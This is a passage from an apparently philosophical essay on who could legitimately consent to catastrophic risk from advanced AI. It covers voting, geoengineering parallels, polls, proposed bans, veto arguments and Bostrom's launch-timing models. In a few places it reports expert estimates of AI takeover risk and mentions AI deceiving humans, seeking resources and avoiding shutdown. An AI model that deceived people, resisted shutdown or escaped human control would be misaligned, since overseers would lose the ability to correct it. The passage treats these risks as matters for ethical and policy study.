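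### Who gets to vote?

In the example with 100 towns, nearly everyone in the country would vote to put all the plants in one place, and nearly everyone in the chosen town would vote against it. The choice of which group votes therefore determines the result.

A natural answer is to give a vote to everyone who has something at stake. Political theorists call this the all-affected principle. Fung and Gray's *The All-Affected Principle* introduces it through Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a Texan billionaire starts cooling the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere. This improves the weather in some regions and worsens storms in others. Even if every American approved, people in the stormier countries would have a claim to influence the decision because it affects them too.

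The idea is at least as old as the sixth-century code of the emperor Justinian, which contains the maxim that what touches all must be approved by all. That sounds like a unanimity rule, but the modern principle requires only that affected people have some influence. The political scientist Robert Dahl popularised the modern version. He thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion available, but he also raised doubts about it. People in one city may all have a stake in its schools but not in the same zoning decision, so the electorate would change from one decision to the next. People who pay more tax might be entitled to more votes. And a friend of Dahl's in Latin America suggested, half seriously, that his compatriots should vote in American elections because the results affected them so profoundly.

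Gould (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle and Labor Rights*, adds that nobody can list everyone a decision will affect, partly because the list includes future generations. Somebody would have to decide who is affected before the vote, and people could dispute who should make that decision, and so on without end. Those who already have power would probably draw up the list. In a worldwide vote, each person would also have only a tiny share of the decision.

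Gould therefore limits the principle to people whose ability to fulfil their basic human rights is seriously at risk. They should have a real opportunity to influence the decision, and in some cases a full vote. This would exclude most of the ways countries affect each other, such as by changing interest rates, but include a serious threat to foreigners' lives.

On this view, one country's vote can't authorize a risk of killing everyone. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so even if all of them voted for such a risk, 96% of the people in danger would have had no say. An American who loses the vote can at least try to replace the US government, but a Kenyan can't. American voters may have the authority to accept a risk for Americans, but it's hard to see how they could have it for Kenyans.

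### The case of geoengineering

Researchers have considered how to get permission from everyone on Earth for solar geoengineering. This technique would offset global warming by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for instance by spreading sulphate particles in the upper atmosphere. It could also change rainfall, threatening farming and water supplies, and nobody could opt out of the altered climate.

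The Oxford Principles, a leading set of proposals for governing geoengineering research, ask researchers to notify and consult the people affected and, where possible, "ideally obtain" their "prior informed consent." Wong, in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, explains why this is difficult. Researchers can't ask billions of people, let alone people who haven't been born, and it is implausible that everyone would agree. They couldn't properly inform anyone either, because the effects are deeply uncertain. It is also unclear how agreement could be voluntary when no one can opt out.

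Wong also considers implied consent, which researchers would infer from people's acceptance of similar risks. But someone has to judge which risks are similar, and that person ends up deciding for everybody else. He argues that many writers demand explicit consent because they favour participatory democracy, in which a decision is legitimate only if the people subject to it take part in making it. People content with elected representatives may find less direct consent sufficient. Wong doesn't choose between these ideals, but he thinks people who invoke consent should admit that they rely on one of them.

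In 2009, David Morrow, Robert Kopp and Michael Oppenheimer proposed rules for geoengineering experiments modelled on medical ethics, including a requirement to obtain the global public's consent in some appropriate form. By 2013 they had decided that the comparison with medicine fails when it comes to consent. They observe in *Political Legitimacy in Decisions about Experiments in Solar Radiation Management* that one patient can join a trial of an antidepressant while another stays out. But a large geoengineering experiment has to change the climate enough to stand out from ordinary variation, so no one can take part unless everyone does.

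They conclude that what matters in a collective decision is whether the body making it has the right to do so. They borrow a standard for such bodies from the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane:

- Democratic states must continue to consent to the body's authority.
- The body must not persist in serious injustice, must keep to its stated purpose and methods, and must do more good than any feasible alternative.
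- It must be open enough about its work for outsiders to challenge and punish its failures.

Morrow and colleagues would also require the agreement of at least the larger undemocratic states, since so many people live in them. Even a unanimous vote of the United Nations General Assembly would not make a body legitimate if the public couldn't hold its experts to account. A legitimate government still has no authority to systematically violate its citizens' basic rights, even if it follows proper procedures.

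This standard is the most fully worked-out substitute for individual consent on a planetary scale, but it moves the veto problem from people to states. If all 193 members of the United Nations had to agree, and each had an independent 1% chance of refusing, the chance of unanimity would be only about 14%. That is far better than the chance with eight billion people, but a farmer whose government agreed on his behalf may never have been asked. The standard also covers only experiments. Morrow and colleagues think full deployment might require stricter conditions, because the consequences would be more serious and longer-lasting.

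In *Solar Geoengineering and Democracy*, Horton, Reynolds and colleagues (2018) disagree with critics who think solar geoengineering is incompatible with democracy altogether. They argue that a decision can be democratic without coming out of public deliberation. They are probably right that elected governments could make such decisions, but that doesn't settle whether one group of governments may make them for everybody else.

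### Has anyone authorized advanced AI?

Häggström considers geoengineering perhaps the closest parallel to releasing a superhuman AI, since both could affect practically everyone alive. He agrees with Hansson that individual vetoes would be unworkable, but he thinks AI companies still need the public's collective consent, given in a democratically legitimate way. Proceeding without it looks to him like an injustice to everyone, even if nothing goes wrong, because the companies' plans would transform work and the rest of society.

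He sets two conditions. AI risk would have to be at the centre of election campaigns, and voters would have to be well informed about it. In August 2025 he wrote that neither condition was met. He does not say which countries would have to hold these elections.

The American midterm elections of November 2026 came closer to meeting the first condition. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that data centres featured prominently in major races. But voters can object to data centres for many reasons unrelated to extinction.

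Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults, provides some evidence on the second condition. The pollsters tested people's knowledge of what AI could already do, and only 24% got at least 12 of the 16 answers right. Just under half accurately assessed AI's ability to deceive humans. Of the highest scorers, 79% considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of the lowest scorers. A better-informed electorate might therefore be more cautious, although people who *described* themselves as advanced or expert were unusually open to unrestricted development.

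### What the polls found

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 30% of adults thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, defined as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". Another 34% thought developers should first have to confirm that they could control it and make it safe, and only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. Bryson Gillette conducted the survey online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

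The institute that published the survey campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, so the wording is worth checking. The pollsters mentioned both enormous benefits and extreme risks. But they also told people that many researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, which may have alarmed some respondents.

A year later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In the same poll, 86% favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In the AP-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% at about the right pace and 8% too slowly. Shortly before the midterms, Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens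 Vote Next Week* (2026) reported that over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligence.

Poll results depend on which options people are offered. In 2025, 64% of Bryson Gillette's sample supported an immediate pause until developers had proved advanced AI safe. When Quinnipiac offered four options in 2026, only 30% chose to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems, while 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. People were hardly less worried than in 2025, so the extra options probably explain most of the difference.

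Even a perfectly worded poll can't authorize anything. Respondents know that nothing will happen as a result, so they have little reason to study the question first. They can't amend the proposal, and nobody is accountable to them if it goes wrong. All these polls also covered only Americans. The Statement on Superintelligence, a 2025 open letter, calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in", among other conditions, as Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports. A favourable poll might show that people were ready to agree, but they would still need a way to give that agreement.

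Polls are more useful as evidence against a claim that people have already agreed. For example, using an AI company's products doesn't show that someone accepts the risks of whatever it builds next, though the company might argue that it does. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 46% of respondents used AI tools at least weekly, while 64% wanted superhuman AI never to be developed or to wait until it was safe, so at least 10% must have been in both groups.

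### Bills and assemblies

By September 2026, legislators in two countries had proposed bans on superintelligent AI (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill with penalties of up to 20 years in prison (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until new federal safety rules were in place (Fortune, 2026, *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''*). In Britain, more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament asked the prime minister to support a ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel. The government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Because these were proposals, they neither authorized the risk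 nor forbade it.

A country owes foreigners less justification for banning a dangerous activity than for permitting it. If Congress allows a company to endanger Kenyans, they can object that they had no vote. A ban restricts people who can vote in American elections, and Congress doesn't normally need foreigners' permission to stop Americans from endangering them.

Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *From Clicks to Consensus*, propose "consent assemblies" for decisions about personal data. A randomly chosen panel of citizens would hear from the different sides, discuss the proposal, and decide whether to consent for the whole population and on what conditions. The panel would meet some of the objections to polls, because its members would have time to learn and could ask for changes.

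The political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, suggest a global assembly on the pace of AI. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) compares the companies and governments to hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts. Each is tempted to chase a hare because it doesn't trust the others to stay. An assembly independent of the companies and governments could help them trust each other to slow down. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI also wants citizens' deliberation to become part of international AI governance. So far these assemblies are only planned, and none has given the companies permission.

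A random panel represents common opinions much better than rare ones. If one person in a thousand refuses a risk, a panel of 150 has an 86% chance of including nobody who does. The panel could unanimously accept the risk while eight million people around the world refused it. That may be acceptable in a body that advises governments, but even a unanimous panel does not show that each person it represents consents.

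### A vote that could be the last

A majority's right to decide depends partly on the losers having a chance to win a later vote. Extinction would take that chance away, and so would an AI that permanently took control from humans, even if it left people alive. Officials who approved the risk would then never have to answer for it. More than two billion children would also bear the risk, though they are too young to vote.

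A vote might still be able to authorize such a risk. Voting to accept a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe differs from voting to abolish elections, because voters will almost certainly be able to reconsider it. Governments have long taken some such risks, for instance by keeping nuclear weapons. But as the probability of catastrophe rises, the losing side can be less sure of getting another vote. At Aaronson's 2%, they would lose that opportunity one time in fifty.

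Voters could reduce the problem by making their permission temporary. They might authorize one system for one year under a fixed limit on risk, and require the company to ask again before building anything more powerful. People who lost the vote would then have a chance to stop the next step, provided the first one hadn't already gone wrong. A vote to wait is easier to undo than a vote to proceed, since voters can approve the same system at the next election, although some people may die because of the delay.

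## Does catastrophic AI risk escape the usual objections to a veto?

A vote lets some people accept a risk on behalf of others, but in some cases one person's refusal seems enough to rule the risk out. Häggström opens his essay with such a case. You are in the back of a taxi with your two closest relatives when the bridge ahead starts to lift for a ship. The driver asks whether to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of a crash that kills all four of you. You say no. If the driver jumped anyway, you would have a serious complaint even if the car landed safely.

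Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who was deciding in August 2025 whether to release the GPT-5 model. He notes three differences. You know the odds in the taxi, but nobody has reliable odds for a new AI model. Far more is at stake with AI, for good and ill. And the driver asked for permission, while Altman asked almost none of the eight billion people he might endanger. Häggström thinks all three differences give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has.

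The difference in stakes is the least convincing of these. If AI also carried a 1% risk, each person would face the same chance of death as in the taxi, and AI might offer them much more than five minutes. The lack of permission is harder to excuse. Yet Häggström accepts Hansson's objection that giving everyone a veto would halt technological progress, so he doesn't conclude that you can veto OpenAI's plans.

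Hansson's objection is about the risks of ordinary technology, such as cars and coal fires. Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI kills most or all people or permanently removes human control. It differs from those risks in ways that might justify an exception.

### A veto over very few projects

The veto argument reaches an absurd conclusion because nearly every collective activity endangers somebody. If people could veto only projects with a substantial chance of killing everyone, daily life, including buses and power stations, would go on as before. A few weapons programmes, some research on viruses and the most advanced AI might need permission.

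It is hard to decide what counts as a substantial risk. Häggström points out that even crossing a street has some chance of starting a global catastrophe. Wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 led to a world war. If any chance at all were enough for a veto, the veto would again cover every act. Häggström himself wouldn't object to a traffic manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of killing him, so the exception needs a threshold.

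Physicists have faced a similar question. Before a new collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, some people feared that it might create a "killer strangelet", a speck of exotic matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to think this impossible. One group also argued from observations of stars that the risk was at most 1 in 50 million, and called this bound safe. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied that bound by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He argued that no government would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people.

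Kent also compared the bound with British rules for nuclear waste, which set a limit of one in a million a year on the risk of an accident that would kill about five people. He calculated that an equally strict limit on the risk of killing everyone would be well below 10⁻¹⁵ a year. He considered the objection that such a limit would make life "unliveable", and answered that nobody had shown this with specific examples. More research before the collider opened could almost certainly have lowered its bound a great deal.

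That may be a good standard for physicists, but the threshold for a veto would have to be far higher. A yearly risk of 10⁻¹⁵ of killing six billion people comes to six expected deaths in a million years. At McCarthy's illustrative risk of one in ten million for driving past someone, a driver would reach that yearly limit after passing sixty people. The exact threshold may not matter much, because the risk from crossing a street is many orders of magnitude below people's estimates of the risk from advanced AI.

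Another possible threshold is the risk of extinction that people already face from nature. Kent puts the yearly risk from large asteroids at between one in a billion and one in 100 million. But he doubts that a natural danger can justify adding an avoidable one. Everyone now alive will probably die within 120 years, but that would hardly excuse an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year.

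### Everyone is on the list

Hansson objected that an engineering project has no precise list of the people it will affect. For extinction, the list is everyone. But as the polls suggest, somebody is bound to refuse, and a single refusal would be enough to veto the risk.

Giving everyone a veto would amount to a ban, because someone would certainly refuse. This is a good reason to reject a veto over cars, since banning cars would be absurd. But it does not refute a veto limited to projects with a substantial chance of killing everyone, because banning those is not absurd, even if it turns out to be a mistake.

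If somebody is certain to refuse, there is little point in asking, and it is unclear what a consent requirement adds to a ban on dangerous projects. One answer is that it explains who has a complaint. If a company goes ahead and nothing goes wrong, a ban implies only that the company broke a rule, whereas a consent requirement implies that it also wronged each person who refused.

### No way out and nothing in return

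Some people who dislike a plant can move away, but nobody can move away from extinction or collect compensation for it. Ordinary people also can't impose a similar risk on an AI company in return, as Anna and Bo do to each other with their car and coal fire. This strengthens the case for a veto, because moving away, compensation and exchanging risks are the usual ways of making a risk acceptable without one.

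An AI company could reply that Hansson's rule requires only that people get a fair share of the gains, not that they get a chance to impose risks in return. If advanced AI cures diseases and makes everyone richer, and everyone bears the same risk, the exchange might look unusually fair.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster economic growth. It models a planner who decides for everyone whether to build transformative AI, which would either kill everyone immediately or greatly speed up growth. The planner accepts more risk if growth would be faster, and also if people are more patient, because the gains come later. But the acceptable risk depends heavily on θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When θ is 1.5 or 2, the planner tolerates almost no risk of extinction.

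In the usual formula for utility, a person with θ = 2 would gain only twice as much from unlimited wealth as from doubling their consumption once, so the prospect of great wealth is a poor reason to risk death. With a lower θ, further growth remains valuable and can justify a larger risk.

The model needs one value of θ for everybody, but people differ. A comfortable professor may have little use for more wealth, while a poor farmer with a sick child may have a great deal of use for it. This is a reason to ask people instead of calculating for them, but also a reason to hesitate before giving the professor a veto, since much of the harm from it would fall on the farmer.

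### No second attempt

A single death from the plant's smoke is as irreversible as extinction, but it leaves other people who can fit a better filter, sue the owners or change the law. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economic study of how people respond to both kinds of risk, adds that people who aren't purely selfish can partly hedge against their own deaths by having children. There is no such hedge against extinction.

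Irreversibility also makes the risk harder to estimate. A patient can ask how many people died in the last thousand similar operations, but there is no record of past extinctions. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out that we shouldn't run an experiment to find out whether AI would cause extinction unless we are already confident that it won't. Even getting indirect evidence usually requires building powerful AI, which increases any risk there is. People would therefore have to consent without the evidence that normally makes consent informed.

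Waiting can cost lives too, but the survivors can end a delay that turns out to be a mistake.

### A handful of firms

If people could veto traffic, almost everyone would have to change how they live, but a veto over the most advanced AI would directly restrict only a few companies. Some people in the field think these companies should hold back anyway. Paul Christiano, who helped invent a common method of training AI with human feedback, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. Two months later, he said the companies should stop their work on better algorithms "right now" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

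The main practical objection is that restraint by a few firms may not be enough. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that halting the race would require coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. Elon Musk, for example, has indicated that he takes part in it because he believes others would build superintelligence without him.

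This makes a veto harder to enforce, but it doesn't make the risk permissible. The taxi driver couldn't excuse the jump by saying you would otherwise have found another reckless driver. Häggström similarly says that explaining why companies race does not excuse them. A company would have a better defence if it could show that its participation made a catastrophe *less* likely, because its withdrawal would then put people in more danger.

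### Which features matter most?

One can test these features with a case that has nearly all of them but no serious harm. Suppose a company wants to launch a satellite that will permanently add one faint point of light to the night sky. The change affects everyone, and nobody can opt out, reverse it, or do the same to the company. Few companies launch such satellites, and this one could easily refrain. Some people might have good reasons to object, but it would be strange to let any one of them stop the launch.

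The opposite case is the plant that gives each neighbour a one-in-ten chance of death. It endangers only one town, the neighbours might be able to move, and the rest of the country would survive to learn from the disaster. Even so, the owners can't reasonably ignore a neighbour who refuses to consent.

The severity and probability of the harm together give people a strong claim to refuse, and each person would lose more in extinction than their own life. Because people cannot escape the risk or be compensated for it, that claim cannot be satisfied in other ways. The claim is also easier to respect because only a small number of projects and firms are involved. The fact that the risk falls on everyone adds least to the case for a veto, since it guarantees that someone will refuse but does not strengthen any one person's complaint.

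### How large is the risk said to be?

A claim that rests on severity and probability is only as reliable as the probability estimate. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that he had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, and that he accused both of "gambling with our lives". He said they were racing to build AI that could improve itself.

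Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he said Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan. He considered current risks low (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*), so his estimate is mainly about future systems.

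Christiano's estimates, from November 2026, are about a different outcome, an AI takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and humans can no longer stop them. In a lecture quoted in *Driverless* (Wells 2026), he warned of a high risk of a takeover within three years, and called it "something like a coin flip" if development continued at full speed. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk for the next year alone was closer to 10% than to 1% (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover, but it need not kill everyone.

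These are the opinions of a few people who worry about AI, so surveys are a useful check. The largest survey discussed here, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), polled 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and asked each of them one of three differently worded questions about extinction. One version asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because some people gave very large numbers.

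The answer depends heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked attendees of a Harvard event on the subject a similar question, and the median answer was between 40% and 60%. People who go to such events are probably more worried than most. Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the risk of extinction from AI this century at only about 3%.

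A more recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), asked 272 experts in late 2025 about smaller disasters. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may revise their answers over several rounds. The experts estimated that, if nobody took further precautions, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. For dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, the average estimate was 21.5%.

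In Saeri and colleagues' study, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to something like democracy. A $100 billion loss would be very bad, but far from extinction. They also caution that their figures summarise what experts believe, not measured frequencies. The study supports taking AI seriously as a danger, but it doesn't show that experts expect a 10% chance of extinction.

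### Reasons to doubt the numbers

Some critics reject the debate over probabilities altogether. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argued in October 2026 that the AI industry had imposed the story of extinction on everyone else. In Ball's account, journalists assume that the people building AI must know best, and the companies benefit from seeming to control a technology of almost supernatural power. Ball thinks the right response is to challenge this framing rather than offer a lower probability of extinction.

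Ball is right that building AI doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects, but his account of the industry's motives fits some people less well than others, such as Coxon, who gave up his job, and Christiano, who wants companies to stop some of their most valuable work. A company that believes the high estimates also can't use Ball's doubts as a defense. If a driver thinks a jump has a 10% chance of killing the passengers and makes it anyway, the passengers can complain even if the jump was perfectly safe.

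In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) doubts that AI can sustain its own improvement. He acknowledges that AI can improve parts of the machinery through which it learns, but he compares this to origin-of-life research, in which chemists have made many components of a cell without making a living one. He thinks people who predict runaway improvement should explain how it would sustain itself.

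That is a fair demand, but AI might become dangerous even if humans keep directing its improvement. Häggström also thinks the burden is on developers to show that the risk is small before they release a system. Klainerman's doubts are a reason to carry on if permission is the default, but they are not enough if people may refuse a serious risk, because uncertainty about a danger doesn't show that it is small.

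AI might also change the world slowly, because people and organisations take time to adapt. If so, people may have time to notice and correct failures, which would make AI more like the technologies Hansson had in mind.

Experts may also disagree because they have read different things. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that only 21% of the AI experts surveyed had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and avoid being shut down. The experts least familiar with such ideas were also the least worried. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to study them.

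### At 10%, 0.1% and one in a million

The case for a veto changes with the size of the risk.

| Chance of killing everyone | Expected deaths among eight billion people | Comparable individual risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million | Ten times the risk in the taxi |
| 0.1% | 8 million | The risk to each neighbour from the gas leak |
| One in a million | 8,000 | One year beside the plant |

At 10%, the case for a veto is very strong. Without one, even a risk this large could be permitted. If the technology that would give everyone perfect health carried a 10% risk of extinction, each person's expected score would be 9. The sick man would gain 1 point and each healthy person would lose 0.9, so the version of contractualism that considers only the strongest individual claim would still favour him. A majority could also vote for the technology, whereas a veto would protect the people who refused.

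If the risk were 0.1%, reasonable people could disagree about whether to accept it. One patient might accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of death for an operation that would greatly improve their life, while another would refuse, and doctors would respect both decisions. With AI, both people would share the same risk, so only one of them can get their way. The risk is serious enough that a company shouldn't impose it on its own authority, but it is less clear that one cautious person should be able to overrule everyone who would accept it.

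If the risk is one in a million, the case for an individual veto is weak. The 8,000 expected deaths are a good reason for regulation, but they are a total across the whole population, and a person who refuses consent can object mainly to their own small share of the risk.

A company may say the risk is one in a million when nobody can confirm it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that its safety analysis contains a serious mistake, and that the true risk in that case is 10%. The overall risk is then about 1% × 10%, or 0.1%, a thousand times what the company claimed. Kent recommends asking whether we would still proceed if the true risk were as high as the evidence allows.

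Sceptics could object that this reasoning gives too much power to anyone with a frightening story. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that Hubinger's estimate is right, and that the risk is otherwise zero, still faces a risk of about 1%, the same as in the taxi. A veto with a threshold therefore needs a way to decide which estimates deserve weight. Kent complained in 2003 that institutions left such judgments to scientists they had chosen themselves. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) similarly argues that technologists are trying to set the acceptable level of AI risk without democratic deliberation.

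## What if refusing advanced AI also puts people at risk?

Stopping advanced AI could also lead to deaths. Suppose advanced AI would produce a cure for heart failure in five years, and one person's veto delays the cure by ten more. Patients whom the cure would have saved will die, and none of them agreed to wait. AI might also help prevent catastrophes such as a pandemic from an engineered virus, whose victims wouldn't have agreed to the delay either.

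The objection to a veto goes like this:

1. Nobody may expose a person to a serious risk of death without that person's consent.
2. Building advanced AI exposes everyone to such a risk, so anyone may veto it.
3. Stopping advanced AI exposes the people it would have saved to such a risk, so they may veto the stop.
4. Somebody will use each veto.
5. So it is wrong to build advanced AI and also wrong to stop it.

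These vetoes conflict, like those in the town with the leaking drums. A defender of the veto will probably deny step 3, arguing that the patients' illness endangers them and the person who refuses AI does not. How much that reply matters depends partly on how many more people would die if AI were delayed.

### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Nick Bostrom, best known for warning about human extinction, argued in 2003 that if people who might live in the future count, even a very long delay in developing technology can be worthwhile to make extinction less likely. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) considers only people alive now. About 170,000 of them die every day, and the rest will die within decades. Bostrom therefore rejects the usual comparison of building superintelligence to Russian roulette and compares it instead to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition.

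His simplest model assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and people live another 1,400 years on average. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. If the probability of disaster is x, launching superintelligence raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to the 40 people already have, the limit would be about 33%.

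A more realistic choice is when to launch. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people die in the meantime. Bostrom's basic timing model sets the yearly death rate at 2.5% now (m₀) and 0.07% after a successful launch (m₁). If safety work reduces the risk of a failed launch at rate r, the model's best moment to launch is when that risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). If the risk falls by a tenth every year, this threshold is about 19%, which means waiting eight months if the risk starts at 20% and more than nine years if it starts at 50%. If safety research achieves nothing, the model favours an immediate launch even at a 95% risk.

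The answer differs in other versions. If people care 3% less about each successive year, safety research achieves nothing and the risk is 50%, never launching is better. If life after success would also be twice as good, launching immediately is again better. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a finished system to study. He therefore tends to favour reaching that stage quickly, then pausing for a few months or years before releasing the system widely.

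The short delays depend heavily on the annual death rate of 2.5%. Bostrom gets this rate by dividing one by 40 years, which assumes that people are as likely to die next year as in any later year. But most people now alive are fairly young and will die decades from now. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.8% of the population a year. Using 0.8% in his formula lengthens the eight-month delay to about eleven years, or somewhat less if one accounts for today's population aging. A long delay would still cause a great many deaths, but the case for hurrying is much weaker than his basic model implies.

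### What about the patient's wishes?

Häggström complains in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". He also doubts that many people would accept a substantial risk of extinction for a chance of living to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree first, though he doesn't ask for everyone's consent.

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader similarly complained that Bostrom's surgery analogy leaves the decision to a social planner and ignores the patient's preferences. Bostrom answered that the patient "presumably gets to make the final decision", and that one can study the consequences of a choice without saying who should make it. That is a reasonable defence of his paper, but it makes the analogy harder for opponents of a veto to use, because a heart patient may refuse surgery even if it would probably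 save their life. The analogy does not settle the matter for AI, however, because eight billion patients would have to undergo the same operation together, including those who refused.

In a further discussion of the paper, other readers objected that considering only people now alive practically guarantees the answer. By the same reasoning, they argued, any earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he does not consider this perspective the whole truth, but thinks it worth working out, as he had done for the opposite perspective in earlier papers. Another critic pointed out that AI could leave people alive in permanent servitude to whoever controlled it, which may be worse than death.

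Some readers also wanted Bostrom to take other ways of extending life more seriously. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine, or in freezing people for later revival, would be a reason to wait longer for superintelligence. But he noted that longevity medicine has progressed slowly and that hardly anyone chooses to be frozen.

### Ruth and Daniel

A delay affects some people more than others, which an average doesn't show. Suppose Ruth is 80 and expects to live ten more years, while her grandson Daniel is 20 and expects to live sixty more. Ruth is optimistic about AI-aided medicine, but Daniel is not. Each wants to live as long as possible, so each will accept development if it raises their own life expectancy.

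| | Ruth | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Years left without advanced AI | 10 | 60 |
| Years left if advanced AI succeeds | 30 | 70 |
| Highest risk worth accepting | 67% | 14% |
| Own estimate of the risk | 5% | 20% |
| Expected years left if development goes ahead | 28.5 | 56 |

Ruth accepts because 28.5 years is more than 10, and Daniel refuses because 56 is less than 60. Better evidence about the risk might end their disagreement. If Daniel adopted Ruth's estimate of 5%, he could expect 66.5 years and would accept. But if Ruth adopted his estimate of 20%, she would still expect 24 years and accept, while he would still refuse. At any risk between 14% and 67%, Ruth would accept and Daniel would refuse even if they agreed on the risk.

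Now suppose Daniel becomes convinced that success would let both of them live for 1,400 years. He would then accept a risk of up to 96%, but he and Ruth may still disagree about timing. Suppose they agree that launching now carries a 20% risk, and that ten years of safety research would reduce it to 5%. Ruth has a 50% chance of dying during those ten years, while Daniel has a 1% chance. If the launch happens now, each has an 80% chance of living to enjoy the benefits. If it happens in ten years, Ruth's chance falls to about 48% and Daniel's rises to 94%.

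Bostrom likewise concludes that, other things being equal, people who are old, sick or poor should want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. Giving priority to the worst off would therefore usually be a reason to hurry. Ruth might prefer to wait for Daniel's sake, and he might prefer to hurry for hers. If they cared equally about both lives, they would launch now, because on average 1.6 of them would live to benefit, compared with 1.4 after a delay. By the same reasoning, a family with one person in Ruth's position and three in Daniel's would wait.

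*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder worried that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk, and Ruth's case shows why. A veto can protect Daniel from the launch or Ruth from the delay, but not both.

### Is blocking a cure the same as doing harm?

One reply to Ruth is that a launch might kill Daniel, whereas a delay would only fail to save her. If Ruth needed a kidney and Daniel refused to donate one, she might die, but few people would say that he had killed her or that she could veto his refusal.

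Vetoing AI involves more than declining to help, though, because somebody has to stop the company. If a gunman keeps a surgeon out of the operating theatre and the patient dies, the gunman has done more than fail to save a life. But blocking a rescue is sometimes permissible. Suppose an ambulance can reach Ruth in time only by speeding along a crowded pavement. A police officer who stops it doesn't wrong her, even if she dies, because she has no claim to a rescue that puts pedestrians in such danger.

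Whether stopping the company is more like stopping the surgeon or the ambulance depends on whether the company needed Daniel's consent. Anyone making the objection has already accepted in step 2 that it did, so a defender of the veto can consistently reject step 3. This reply answers the charge that the vetoes contradict each other, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks the company never needed permission.

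### Is it worse to create a risk than to leave one in place?

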